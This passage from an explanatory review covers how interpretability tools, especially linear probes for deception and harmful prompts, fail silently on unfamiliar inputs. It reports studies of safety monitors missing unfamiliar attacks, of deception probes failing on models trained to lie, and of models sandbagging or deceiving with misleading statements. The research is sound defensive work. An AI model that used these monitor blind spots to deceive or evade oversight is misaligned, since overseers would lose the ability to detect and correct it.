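# How interpretability tools fail silently on inputs that break their assumptions

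## What the tools assume, and what makes a failure silent

Interpretability is the field of AI research that studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Its tools turn the numbers a network computes along the way into something a person can read, such as a label, a score for each word of the input, a diagram of the parts that carry out a task, or a list of concepts. Developers use these tools to debug models, audit them for hidden faults, and monitor them in use.

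Each tool assumes something about the network or its inputs. A deception detector is useful only if deception leaves the same trace in new conversations as in the detector's training examples. When the assumption fails, most tools still return an answer in the usual form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists tools that "fail silently in deployment" among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety. Its example is a steering vector, a set of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. The vector works on the test set but corrupts the model when the inputs in deployment differ.

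### Activations, layers, tokens and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the network computes at one layer for one token is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the running vector. The activation after layer ℓ is therefore a sum:

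h(ℓ) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

The term h(0) is the token's starting vector, or embedding. The attention terms carry information from one token to another, and the MLP terms transform the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and most of the tools below read from it.

An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Much of the field relies on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction. If it does, a researcher can measure how strongly the concept is present by projecting the activation onto that direction. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Simple classifiers and steering along single directions work for many concepts, but other studies have found concepts that no single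 direction captures.

### What goes into each tool and what comes out

A probe is a small classifier that takes one activation and returns a label with a probability, for example "positive sentiment, 0.93". The common linear probe multiplies the activation by a set of weights, adds a constant and converts the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on activations whose labels they know. High accuracy shows that the label can be read from the activation, but not that the network uses that information.

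An attribution method takes a network, one input and one output, and returns a score for each part of the input, usually drawn as a heat map over words or pixels. Some methods compute how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part. Others approximate the output as a sum of separate contributions, measured against a baseline input. Different methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction.

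A circuit search starts with a network, a set of prompts for one task, and a measure of success on that task. The researcher replaces activations inside the network with other values (activation patching), records how much the output changes, and keeps the components and connections that matter. These form a circuit, a subset of the network said to carry out the task. The circuit usually comes with a faithfulness score, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is intact. Some newer searches produce a circuit for a single prompt.

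A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts one activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and uses them to reconstruct the activation as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 entries for the small language model Gemma-2-2B, with between 80 and 320 entries active at a time. Each entry is called a latent. A person or another language model labels it by reading the texts on which it is most active, and users then tend to assume that the latent represents just the concept named in the label.

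### Structural assumptions and silent failures

A tool makes a structural assumption when it relies on the model, its activations or its inputs being organised in a certain way. For example, it may assume that a label matches one concept, that a task runs on one mechanism, or that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation. A silent failure is a wrong output with the same form and apparent confidence as a right one. A probe that wrongly returns 0.99 on a strange input has failed silently, while a score of 0.5 would at least have indicated uncertainty. A flag is a signal, available when the tool is in use, that its output on a particular input should not be trusted. Whether a tool has such flags is a separate question from how often it is wrong.

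An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source than the data on which researchers fitted or checked the tool. Two kinds of shift can then occur, together or separately. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the activations h, so they look different from those the tool was fitted on. Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of y given h, where y is the concept that h stands for. The activations may then look familiar but stand for something different.

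A failure of the tool is also different from a failure of the model. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine article *el*. One neuron drives the choice of article. In the toy training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so "responds to doctors" and "responds to male people" both describe the neuron correctly on every example. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which is a bias worth fixing. If it responds to male people, it only expresses the person's gender, and its role in the choice is no evidence of bias. An analyst who picks the wrong description will either report a bias the model doesn't have or miss one it does. Only inputs that fit one description but not the other, such as a sentence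 about a female doctor, can show which is right.

Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which researchers identified a "refusal" latent on chat-formatted text. Their interpretation of the latent did not hold when the same model processed ordinary web text, though the model itself had not broken.

### A probe far from its training data

A two-dimensional example shows why a probe's output can conceal this. Suppose activations have just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the fitted probe has weights (2, 0) and no constant. Its probability for the positive label is

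p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x₁))

Suppose also that every training point lay within distance 2 of the origin. The probe's sum on such a point could be at most 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. The point (10, 50) lies about 51 units from the origin, more than 25 times as far out as any training point. Its sum is 20 and its probability is 0.999999998, which is higher than the probe could give any training point. The formula uses only a point's side of the line x₁ = 0 and its distance from that line, not its distance from the training data.

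A user who had kept the range of training sums might notice that 20 is above the maximum of 4. But that check would miss the point (1, 50), whose sum of 2 and probability of 0.88 are exactly what the probe returns for (1, 0), a point in the middle of the training region. The outputs are identical because x₂ has weight zero. To tell the two points apart, the user would have to examine the activation itself, where a simple measure of distance from the training data would catch (1, 50).

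That remedy works only for covariate shift. If the positive side of the x₁ axis represents the opposite label in a new context, the point (1, 0) still gets 0.88 for the old label. That answer is wrong, but the output and the activation both look ordinary.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

One drastic way to break a tool's assumptions is to apply it where there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a widely studied language model. The researchers gave BERT entirely random weights and fed it 300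 film reviews. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with non-trivial accuracy.

The correlations are the easy case, since a standard correction for multiple tests removes them. The harder one is a result that is large compared with guessing and unremarkable compared with a random network. To detect it, the paper proposes running the same tool on B randomised copies of the network and computing

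p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 copies it is 0.0099. The researchers applied the test with 100 copies to three probing tasks:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies.
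- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers stayed above the random copies.
- **Locations of places.** In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone. Random layers on top of the trained embeddings lowered this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model were clearly better than that, so here a real finding survived, though a smaller one than a comparison with guessing suggests.

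These results are consistent with trained BERT containing information about sentiment and grammar. But a probe's ability to decode that information does not show that the network learned to compute it, because much of it is already present in the words and a random network passes it through.

SAEs behave similarly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. They had a language model write a label for each of 100 latents per SAE and tested whether the label helped identify the tokens that activated the latent. The scores for random and trained networks were often close, especially in the larger models. They fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector.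 A more targeted measure found a difference that these scores missed. In random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while in trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the tool instead of the network. They fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or kept its dictionary close to a random start, and trained the rest. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The variant kept close to its start is a weaker control than a fully frozen dictionary, because its dictionary directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees. A synthetic test with 3,200 known features avoids this problem. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, three of four SAE designs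 recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features while still explaining 71% of the variance in the activations.

Controls can also target the data. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to study how language models represent abstraction, but ended up testing their own methods. One method, property inference, trains a model to predict human-listed properties of a word ("has fur", "is loud") from its embedding, and treats success as evidence that the embedding encodes those properties. They repeated this with shuffled properties and with random noise. They also estimated a ceiling for each dataset by predicting the properties from themselves.

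| Dataset and measure | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, F1 on top ten | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan, F1 on top ten | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder, rank correlation | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly equal to the real ones, but the shuffled scores are less than half as high. They are still far above noise, even though shuffled properties should carry no meaning. In a narrower and more damaging test, the researchers replaced each word's correct category with a random one and left its other properties alone, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A user who relied on that score to show that embeddings encode categories would have had almost no sign that the categories were wrong.

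The researchers also read attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on each other token. This method assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word that entered there. By the middle layers, though, the vectors mixed several positions and had drifted far from the original words. The maps still looked linguistically sensible after the researchers shuffled the embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. The paper reports no score for how sensible the maps looked, so the property-inference results are stronger evidence.

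Some controls are too weak to show that a network has learned something. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, compares them with untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. It rejects the more familiar control, shuffling labels, because the physical quantities vary smoothly over space and shuffling destroys that smoothness. Every smooth quantity then scores higher than its shuffled version, whether or not the network learned anything about it.

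A labelling method can pass a good control and still produce labels that fail a causal test. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the researchers labelled each SAE latent with the next token most over-represented when it was active, and accepted only strong associations. This rule rejected all 16 fake latents they tried. They then removed accepted latents from the model and checked whether predictions of the labelled token suffered more than other predictions. This held for 45% of 405 latents, against 0.5% of comparable latents with other labels. The labels therefore carry real information, but more than half failed the test. An insensitive test could explain some of these failures. In the two of four set-ups where the researchers could validate the test, it detected 90% of directions built to have an effect, but only 40% of the labelled latents passed. Activating latents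 where they were normally silent supported 65%, so failing one test does not prove a latent irrelevant.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from such results that an explanation is a statistical estimate and that researchers should report it like one. On this view, they first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. The best explanation is the one of those kinds with the lowest average error on the questions. They then report the remaining error, how much the result varies with the sample and the random seed, and how it compares with results from random or otherwise altered networks.

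Random networks cannot expose every fault. Several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The paper's example is a network that copies a binary input X to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does one containing only B. Preferring smaller circuits does not help, because the two are the same size. Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 rules out the B-only circuit, because the real network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the A-only circuit, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. The researchers could tell in advance which interventions would separate the candidates here. In a large network, where backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, nobody has a general method for finding such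 interventions.

The paper argues that most fixes for these faults so far, such as limits on a probe's complexity or random baselines, are statistical and were introduced one at a time. That is a fair answer to the objection that the faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. However, the paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses, and much interpretability research could plausibly qualify. Comparison with random networks also assesses a tool over a whole dataset, so it doesn't warn a user when the tool fails on a particular input.

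### Which assumptions papers state

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether published papers on the internal mechanisms of networks state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports one causal explanation over its rivals. Activation patching, for instance, requires that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. Reading an SAE causally requires that its dictionary matches the units the model uses, and that those units do not break down into simpler ones. Combining probing with information removal requires that the removal is complete.

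They selected ten well-known papers by hand, covering circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods, and one person coded them. None had a section dedicated to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions in part, and four stated none. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did so in part. The other two kept the score and the claim separate, and both were studies of how such methods fail.

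In a follow-up, two coders reviewed 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. They found that 19 to 26 of the papers substituted scores for assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section. The evidence from main texts therefore rests on ten hand-picked papers. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu accept that their samples cannot show how common the practice is across the field.

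They ask researchers to state in the abstract whether a paper makes a causal claim, name the strategy behind the claim, list its assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress them, and explain what would change if they failed. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language, which lets researchers avoid it by rewording. They answer the objection that formal disclosure is premature by saying that they prescribe no particular framework and ask only for assumptions that the researchers' own experiments already require.

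The strongest objection to such sections is that they would become boilerplate. Lin and Liu propose guidance to help reviewers tell substantive assumptions from a perfunctory checklist. But their own two coders, using a shared rubric, seldom agreed beyond chance on what counted as disclosure. Lin and Liu take this as a reason for a standard format, but reviewers could well have the same trouble deciding whether a paper had met it.

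## Probes: one label taken for one concept

Developers name a probe's output after the label they used to train the probe, such as "deceptive" or "harmful". Reading that output as a measurement of deception or harm assumes that the label matches one concept inside the network, and that the probe responds to this concept rather than to something that accompanied it in the training texts.

### How developers train a probe

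Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most probes come from the same five steps:

1. Collect texts and label each one, here 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless request.
2. Run the texts through the language model and save the activations at one layer, often a middle one. The language model itself does not change.
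3. Combine the activations of a text's tokens, most simply by averaging them.
4. Fit the weights w and the constant b that turn an activation x into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). An optimiser adjusts w and b to reduce the average logistic loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is the label. For a text labelled 1, an output of 0.9 costs 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30.
5. Choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The DeepMind team chose it on separate validation texts by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses.

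The loss depends only on activations and labels, so any property that separates the 1s from the 0s in the training texts will reduce it, whether or not the developers meant to label that property.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose activations have two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The second, x₂, is +1 if the request begins with "How to" and −1 if it doesn't. In the training texts every harmful request begins with "How to" and no harmless one does, so the probe only ever sees the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With b = 0, its sum on these points is w₁ + w₂ or the negative of that. All weights with the same total therefore give the same outputs and the same loss. They disagree once the features separate:

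| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Harmful, "How to" (training) | Harmful, other wording | Harmless, "How to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| (0, 4) | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| (6, −2) | 0.982 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Testing on held-out texts from the same source cannot show which weights are right, because those texts contain the same two points.

The training procedure determines which of the tied solutions the probe learns. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, and a penalty on their squares favours (2, 2), which gives an output of 0.5 that at least looks uncertain. But a cue such as phrasing may affect more coordinates of the activation than the concept does. If "How to" affects three coordinates and harm affects one, the penalty spreads the weight evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1). A harmful request with other wording then has a sum of 1 −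 3 = −2, and the probe returns 0.12, which is wrong but doesn't look uncertain.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) notes that logistic regression can miss a concept's direction even when nothing is confounded with it. On separable data, it converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which tilts if another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the concept's. The paper instead proposes using the arrow from the average negative example to the average positive one. This removes the tilt but doesn't separate the concept from a feature confounded with it. In the two-number example, the arrow points along (1, 1).

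According to *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, put most of their weight on directions along which the activations barely vary. The covariance between these directions and the label is no larger than sampling error and does not replicate on new prompts. Swapping the part of the activation along these directions between two inputs also fails to change the network's output as it should, which suggests the network does not use them. The paper does not guarantee that a penalised probe will find the directions the network does use.

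A probe can score above chance on representations that do not contain the concept, as long as a correlated feature is present. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports experiments in which this happened, and the probes' accuracy rose with the strength of the correlation.

### Truth and the word "not"

An early demonstration of this problem in language models involved probes for truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and tested each on a topic missing from its training data. The results looked good. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, got similar results with LLaMA 30B. They then added negations, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

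Probes that scored 81 to 83% on scientific facts scored 37 to 41% on the negated versions. On statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50%, and five of the six probes did worse. A probe that classified 82% of the original facts correctly and ignored "not" entirely would classify only 18% of the negated ones correctly, so these probes seem to have ignored it in part.

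When Levinstein and Herrmann trained on negated statements about companies as well as the original facts, accuracy on the negated facts rose only a little, to between 53 and 60%.

They argue that the difficulty goes beyond negation. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is clear, and for such statements truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed, appearing in textbooks or being easy to verify online. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. Adding debatable statements would separate truth from these properties, but nobody could label those statements with confidence.

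Training probes without labels did not solve the problem. Contrast-Consistent Search, a 2022 method, trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation. It rewards the probe for giving the two statements probabilities that sum to 1 and lie far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met these conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57%. At two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect the word "not", giving an average probability of 0.97 or 0.99 to statements without a negation and 0.04 or 0.01 to statements with one.

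Later researchers largely overcame this failure. *Truth is Universal* reports a classifier, designed to handle negated statements, that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The general argument about properties that coincide with truth still holds, because it does not depend on negation.

### Harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes meant to detect malicious prompts. They trained the probes on the last token's activation in seven models, using one collection of harmless prompts and one of two collections of harmful ones. They report accuracy above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but drops of 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other collections.

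Accuracy fell much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The probes were right 0 to 43% of the time on two new collections of harmful prompts, and 79 to 95% of the time on a new collection of harmless prompts, where some drops were as small as 4 points. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whatever the prompts asked for. A safety monitor that makes these errors misses attacks without raising an alarm that a person might investigate.

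Wang and colleagues used several controls to find out what the probes had learned:

- A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences, with no access to the model, was 84 to 100% accurate on the original collections.
- They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious.
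- They then had GPT-4o rephrase the harmless versions. Accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%.
- On harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as questions about killing a Python process, the probes raised false alarms 40 to 80% of the time.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional phrasing and trigger words. The replacement test and the alarming vocabulary support this well. The rephrasing test is weaker evidence, because these probes tend to classify any unfamiliar prompt as harmless and would therefore label rephrased harmless prompts correctly just because the wording was unfamiliar. Rephrased harmful prompts would have been a useful comparison. When asked directly, three of the models classified 96.5 to 100% of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, so the probes' failure was not due to the models being unable to recognise harm.

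Accuracy on a collection with only one class also depends heavily on the threshold. If every score drops by the same amount, accuracy on harmful prompts can fall to zero even though each harmful prompt still scores higher than each harmless one. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the harmful prompt scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee that the old threshold still works.

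By this measure, too, probes perform worse on new sources, though the drop is smaller. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeatedly trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the remaining one. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.918 on the held-out datasets, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The paper describes what the probes learned as a mixture of harmful intent and surface features of particular datasets.

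Developers can remove some of these cues by choosing better training examples. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. On types of prompt missing from the training data, these probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, so they used information beyond vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

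Tsatsos also found that a change in the activations does not always damage a probe. Further training of the language models rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees. But the AUC of probes fitted before that training changed by no more than 0.027 on the original type of prompt.

### Deception is several things

The label "deception" may cover several concepts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies probes trained on pairs of instructions. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one, and the same factual statement follows both. The researchers leave out the last five tokens so that the probe must rely on the effect of the instruction, not on whether the completed statement is true.

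Across 2,000 such probes trained on Gemma 2 9B, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the wording accounted for 71.0%. Two probes labeled "deceptive" can therefore behave very differently because their developers described deception differently. The small figure for layers is less informative because the Gemma experiment compared only three layers.

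Natarajan and colleagues then tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest responses. The average AUC was 0.689 with the standard instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative, and 0.797 when a different probe was chosen for each dataset. Those probes came from a set written for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluff and exaggeration.

The gain of 0.108 is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset using results on that same dataset. When they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested on the other, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Matching the probe to the type of deception therefore helps, but the matching probe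 may not be the best one. The probes' scores also fell into a few groups, one of which covered evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, so the 16 types do not correspond to 16 separate directions.

The averages obscure how poorly the standard probe did on lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. Its AUC there was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond when the model departs from what its role calls for. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets themselves reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

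A probe's label may not cover every kind of deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) observes that probes for truth can detect deception only if deceiving always involves saying something false. Some of the three models he tested reliably deceived with statements that were misleading but not false.

A probe's accuracy can also depend on whether the model was prompted or trained to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models they had trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. On prompted lies, the median for detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning was between 0.81 and 0.85. On trained lies, an established deception probe scored 0.52, close to chance, and a new probe, which reads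 activations after the model is asked whether it lied, scored 0.65. On one family of models, the new probe worked well when a prompt produced the behaviour and failed only when training produced it, which suggests that the training itself caused the failure.

### Finding the directions that transfer

If many directions fit the training data, some of them may also work on other data. Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for such directions in Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. The probe's AUC was 0.87 when the model had to confirm a lie about insider trading, 0.71 when the model reported on its trades, and 0.61 when it deliberately underperformed on a task.

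They then broke the role-play activations down into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They kept the first 100 and added components from these to the probe one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The weights still came only from the role-play data. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUC from 0.71 to 0.93 on the trading reports and from 0.61 to 0.83 on deliberate underperformance.

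The original probe did not indicate which components these were. A probe restricted to the original's most heavily weighted components transferred no better. One restricted to the components with the most variance did not do well on the two harder datasets either.

This search needs labels from the new dataset, which a user facing an unexpected input does not have. Yoo and Skapars instead showed a language model the texts at both extremes of each component and asked it how likely the contrast was to help detect deception elsewhere. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the AUC to 0.88 on trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the search with labels. On deliberate underperformance, the AUC reached only 0.66, closing 25% of the gap. The study covers one model and one training dataset, but it shows that a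 probe's training data can contain a direction that generalises even when the usual fitting procedure selects others.

### How performance decays with distance

Most of these studies compare familiar data with unfamiliar data, without grading how unfamiliar it is. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) built a framework called ProbeDrift to grade this. They trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and drew the examples from sources increasingly different from the test data.

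Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). To compute it, they discard answers one by one, starting with those that the probe rates least reliable, and plot the average correctness of the answers that remain. They then compare the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for a perfect ordering:

PRR = (area for the probe − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

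If random discarding gives an area of 0.60, a perfect order gives 0.85 and the probe gives 0.75, the PRR is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. A PRR of 0 means the probe is no better than random discarding, and a negative PRR means it is worse.

The table shows results for one of the most robust probes in the study, a small neural network trained on middle-layer activations. The last row shows the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer, a baseline that needs no training.

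| Source of training data | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Llama 3.1 8B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Untrained baseline | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

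On short answers, the probe's performance declines gradually and stays above chance, but the probe is less useful than the baseline in every unfamiliar setting. Someone who tested only on Llama's familiar data would have chosen the probe, which would have been the wrong choice for anything else. On long answers, the probe falls almost to chance at the first step, and the baseline is no better.

The decay does not follow the intended order exactly, since training on one dataset from the same task gave worse results than training on several from a different task. In the short-answer tests, the same-task dataset was medical questions, which may differ from general trivia more than the shared task suggests. Small differences in the table also mean little, because results in the different-task setting had a standard deviation of 0.05 across repeated runs. The size of the decay also depends on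 how correctness is measured. When a language model judged Llama's short answers, the probe's score fell from 0.68 on familiar data to 0.48 after training on several datasets from a different task, a smaller loss than in the table.

The activations still contain the information the probe needs. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still perform well when trained and tested on each source separately. They conclude that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one source to another, which is called conditional shift. For example, the predictions of a simple regression on biomedical questions had a correlation of 0.35 with answer quality when it was fitted on the same dataset, but −0.07 when it was fitted on many other datasets and −0.09 after a change of task.

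However, refitting cannot show exactly what went wrong. The meaning of a direction may have changed, or the original probe may have picked a direction that was never reliable, as in the "How to" example. In both cases the user sees an ordinary score. Yoo and Skapars's results suggest that picking unreliable directions explains at least part of the failure in deception probes, because weights fitted only on the old data worked on the new data once the probe used the right components.

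### Varied data and the choice of layer

Stacey and colleagues found that several design choices have little effect on a probe's performance on familiar data but a large effect on unfamiliar data. On short answers from Llama, the middle-layer probe scored 0.63 on familiar data and the last-layer probe 0.54. When trained on data from a different task, they scored 0.35 and −0.14 respectively. Averaging over all the tokens of a response also worked better than using only the last token when the test data differed greatly from the training data. Quadrupling the training data from the same sources brought small, inconsistent gains.

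Probing the middle layer instead of the last does not reliably improve accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar harmful prompts, the switch raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in two models and lowered it by 10 points in a third. Accuracy remained below 50% in all three.

The more common advice is to vary the training data. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes needed both diverse data and a suitable architecture to generalise broadly, and that the architecture mainly helped with long inputs. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. How much variety a probe needs depends on its label, and some labels need little. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on one kind of grammatical error and tested them on others. Most still worked, though less accurately than on the kind they were trained on.

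Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured this difference for three labels. He divided the examples for each label into kinds. For instance, a reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a source or adding embellishments. He then trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others:

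| Label | AUC on other kinds, generated examples | AUC on other kinds, real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Probes learned any single kind of example about equally easily for all three labels, reaching half the possible improvement with a median of 7 to 11 generated examples. The labels differ in how much learning one kind helps with the others. "High-stakes" behaves much like one concept, so more varied examples help little. "Follows the instruction" behaves more like several concepts, and its probe needs examples of each.

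A developer can run the same test on generated examples before deployment, without access to real users' conversations. A low score is a sign that the label covers several concepts, but a high score applies only to the kinds of example the developer thought to include.

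## Fixed context: directions that change meaning and inputs that grow longer

Developers usually fit a probe on short, self-contained texts and then apply it throughout long conversations. They assume that a direction that separates true from false answers in a short, neutral prompt will separate them the same way at turn 30 of a chat or after 100,000 tokens of code. This assumption can fail because the conversation changes what the direction represents, or because the other tokens in a long input outweigh the few that matter.

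### Measuring factuality during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested the assumption on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They prepared sets of yes/no questions in which each answer was factually correct about half the time. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and the model's identity. Other questions were about the topic of one particular conversation.

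The researchers ran the model on each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and saved the activation at that word. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, which gave them a "factuality" direction. To follow this direction through a conversation, they added the test questions after successive turns (a turn is one user message and the reply) and computed a margin score:

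margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

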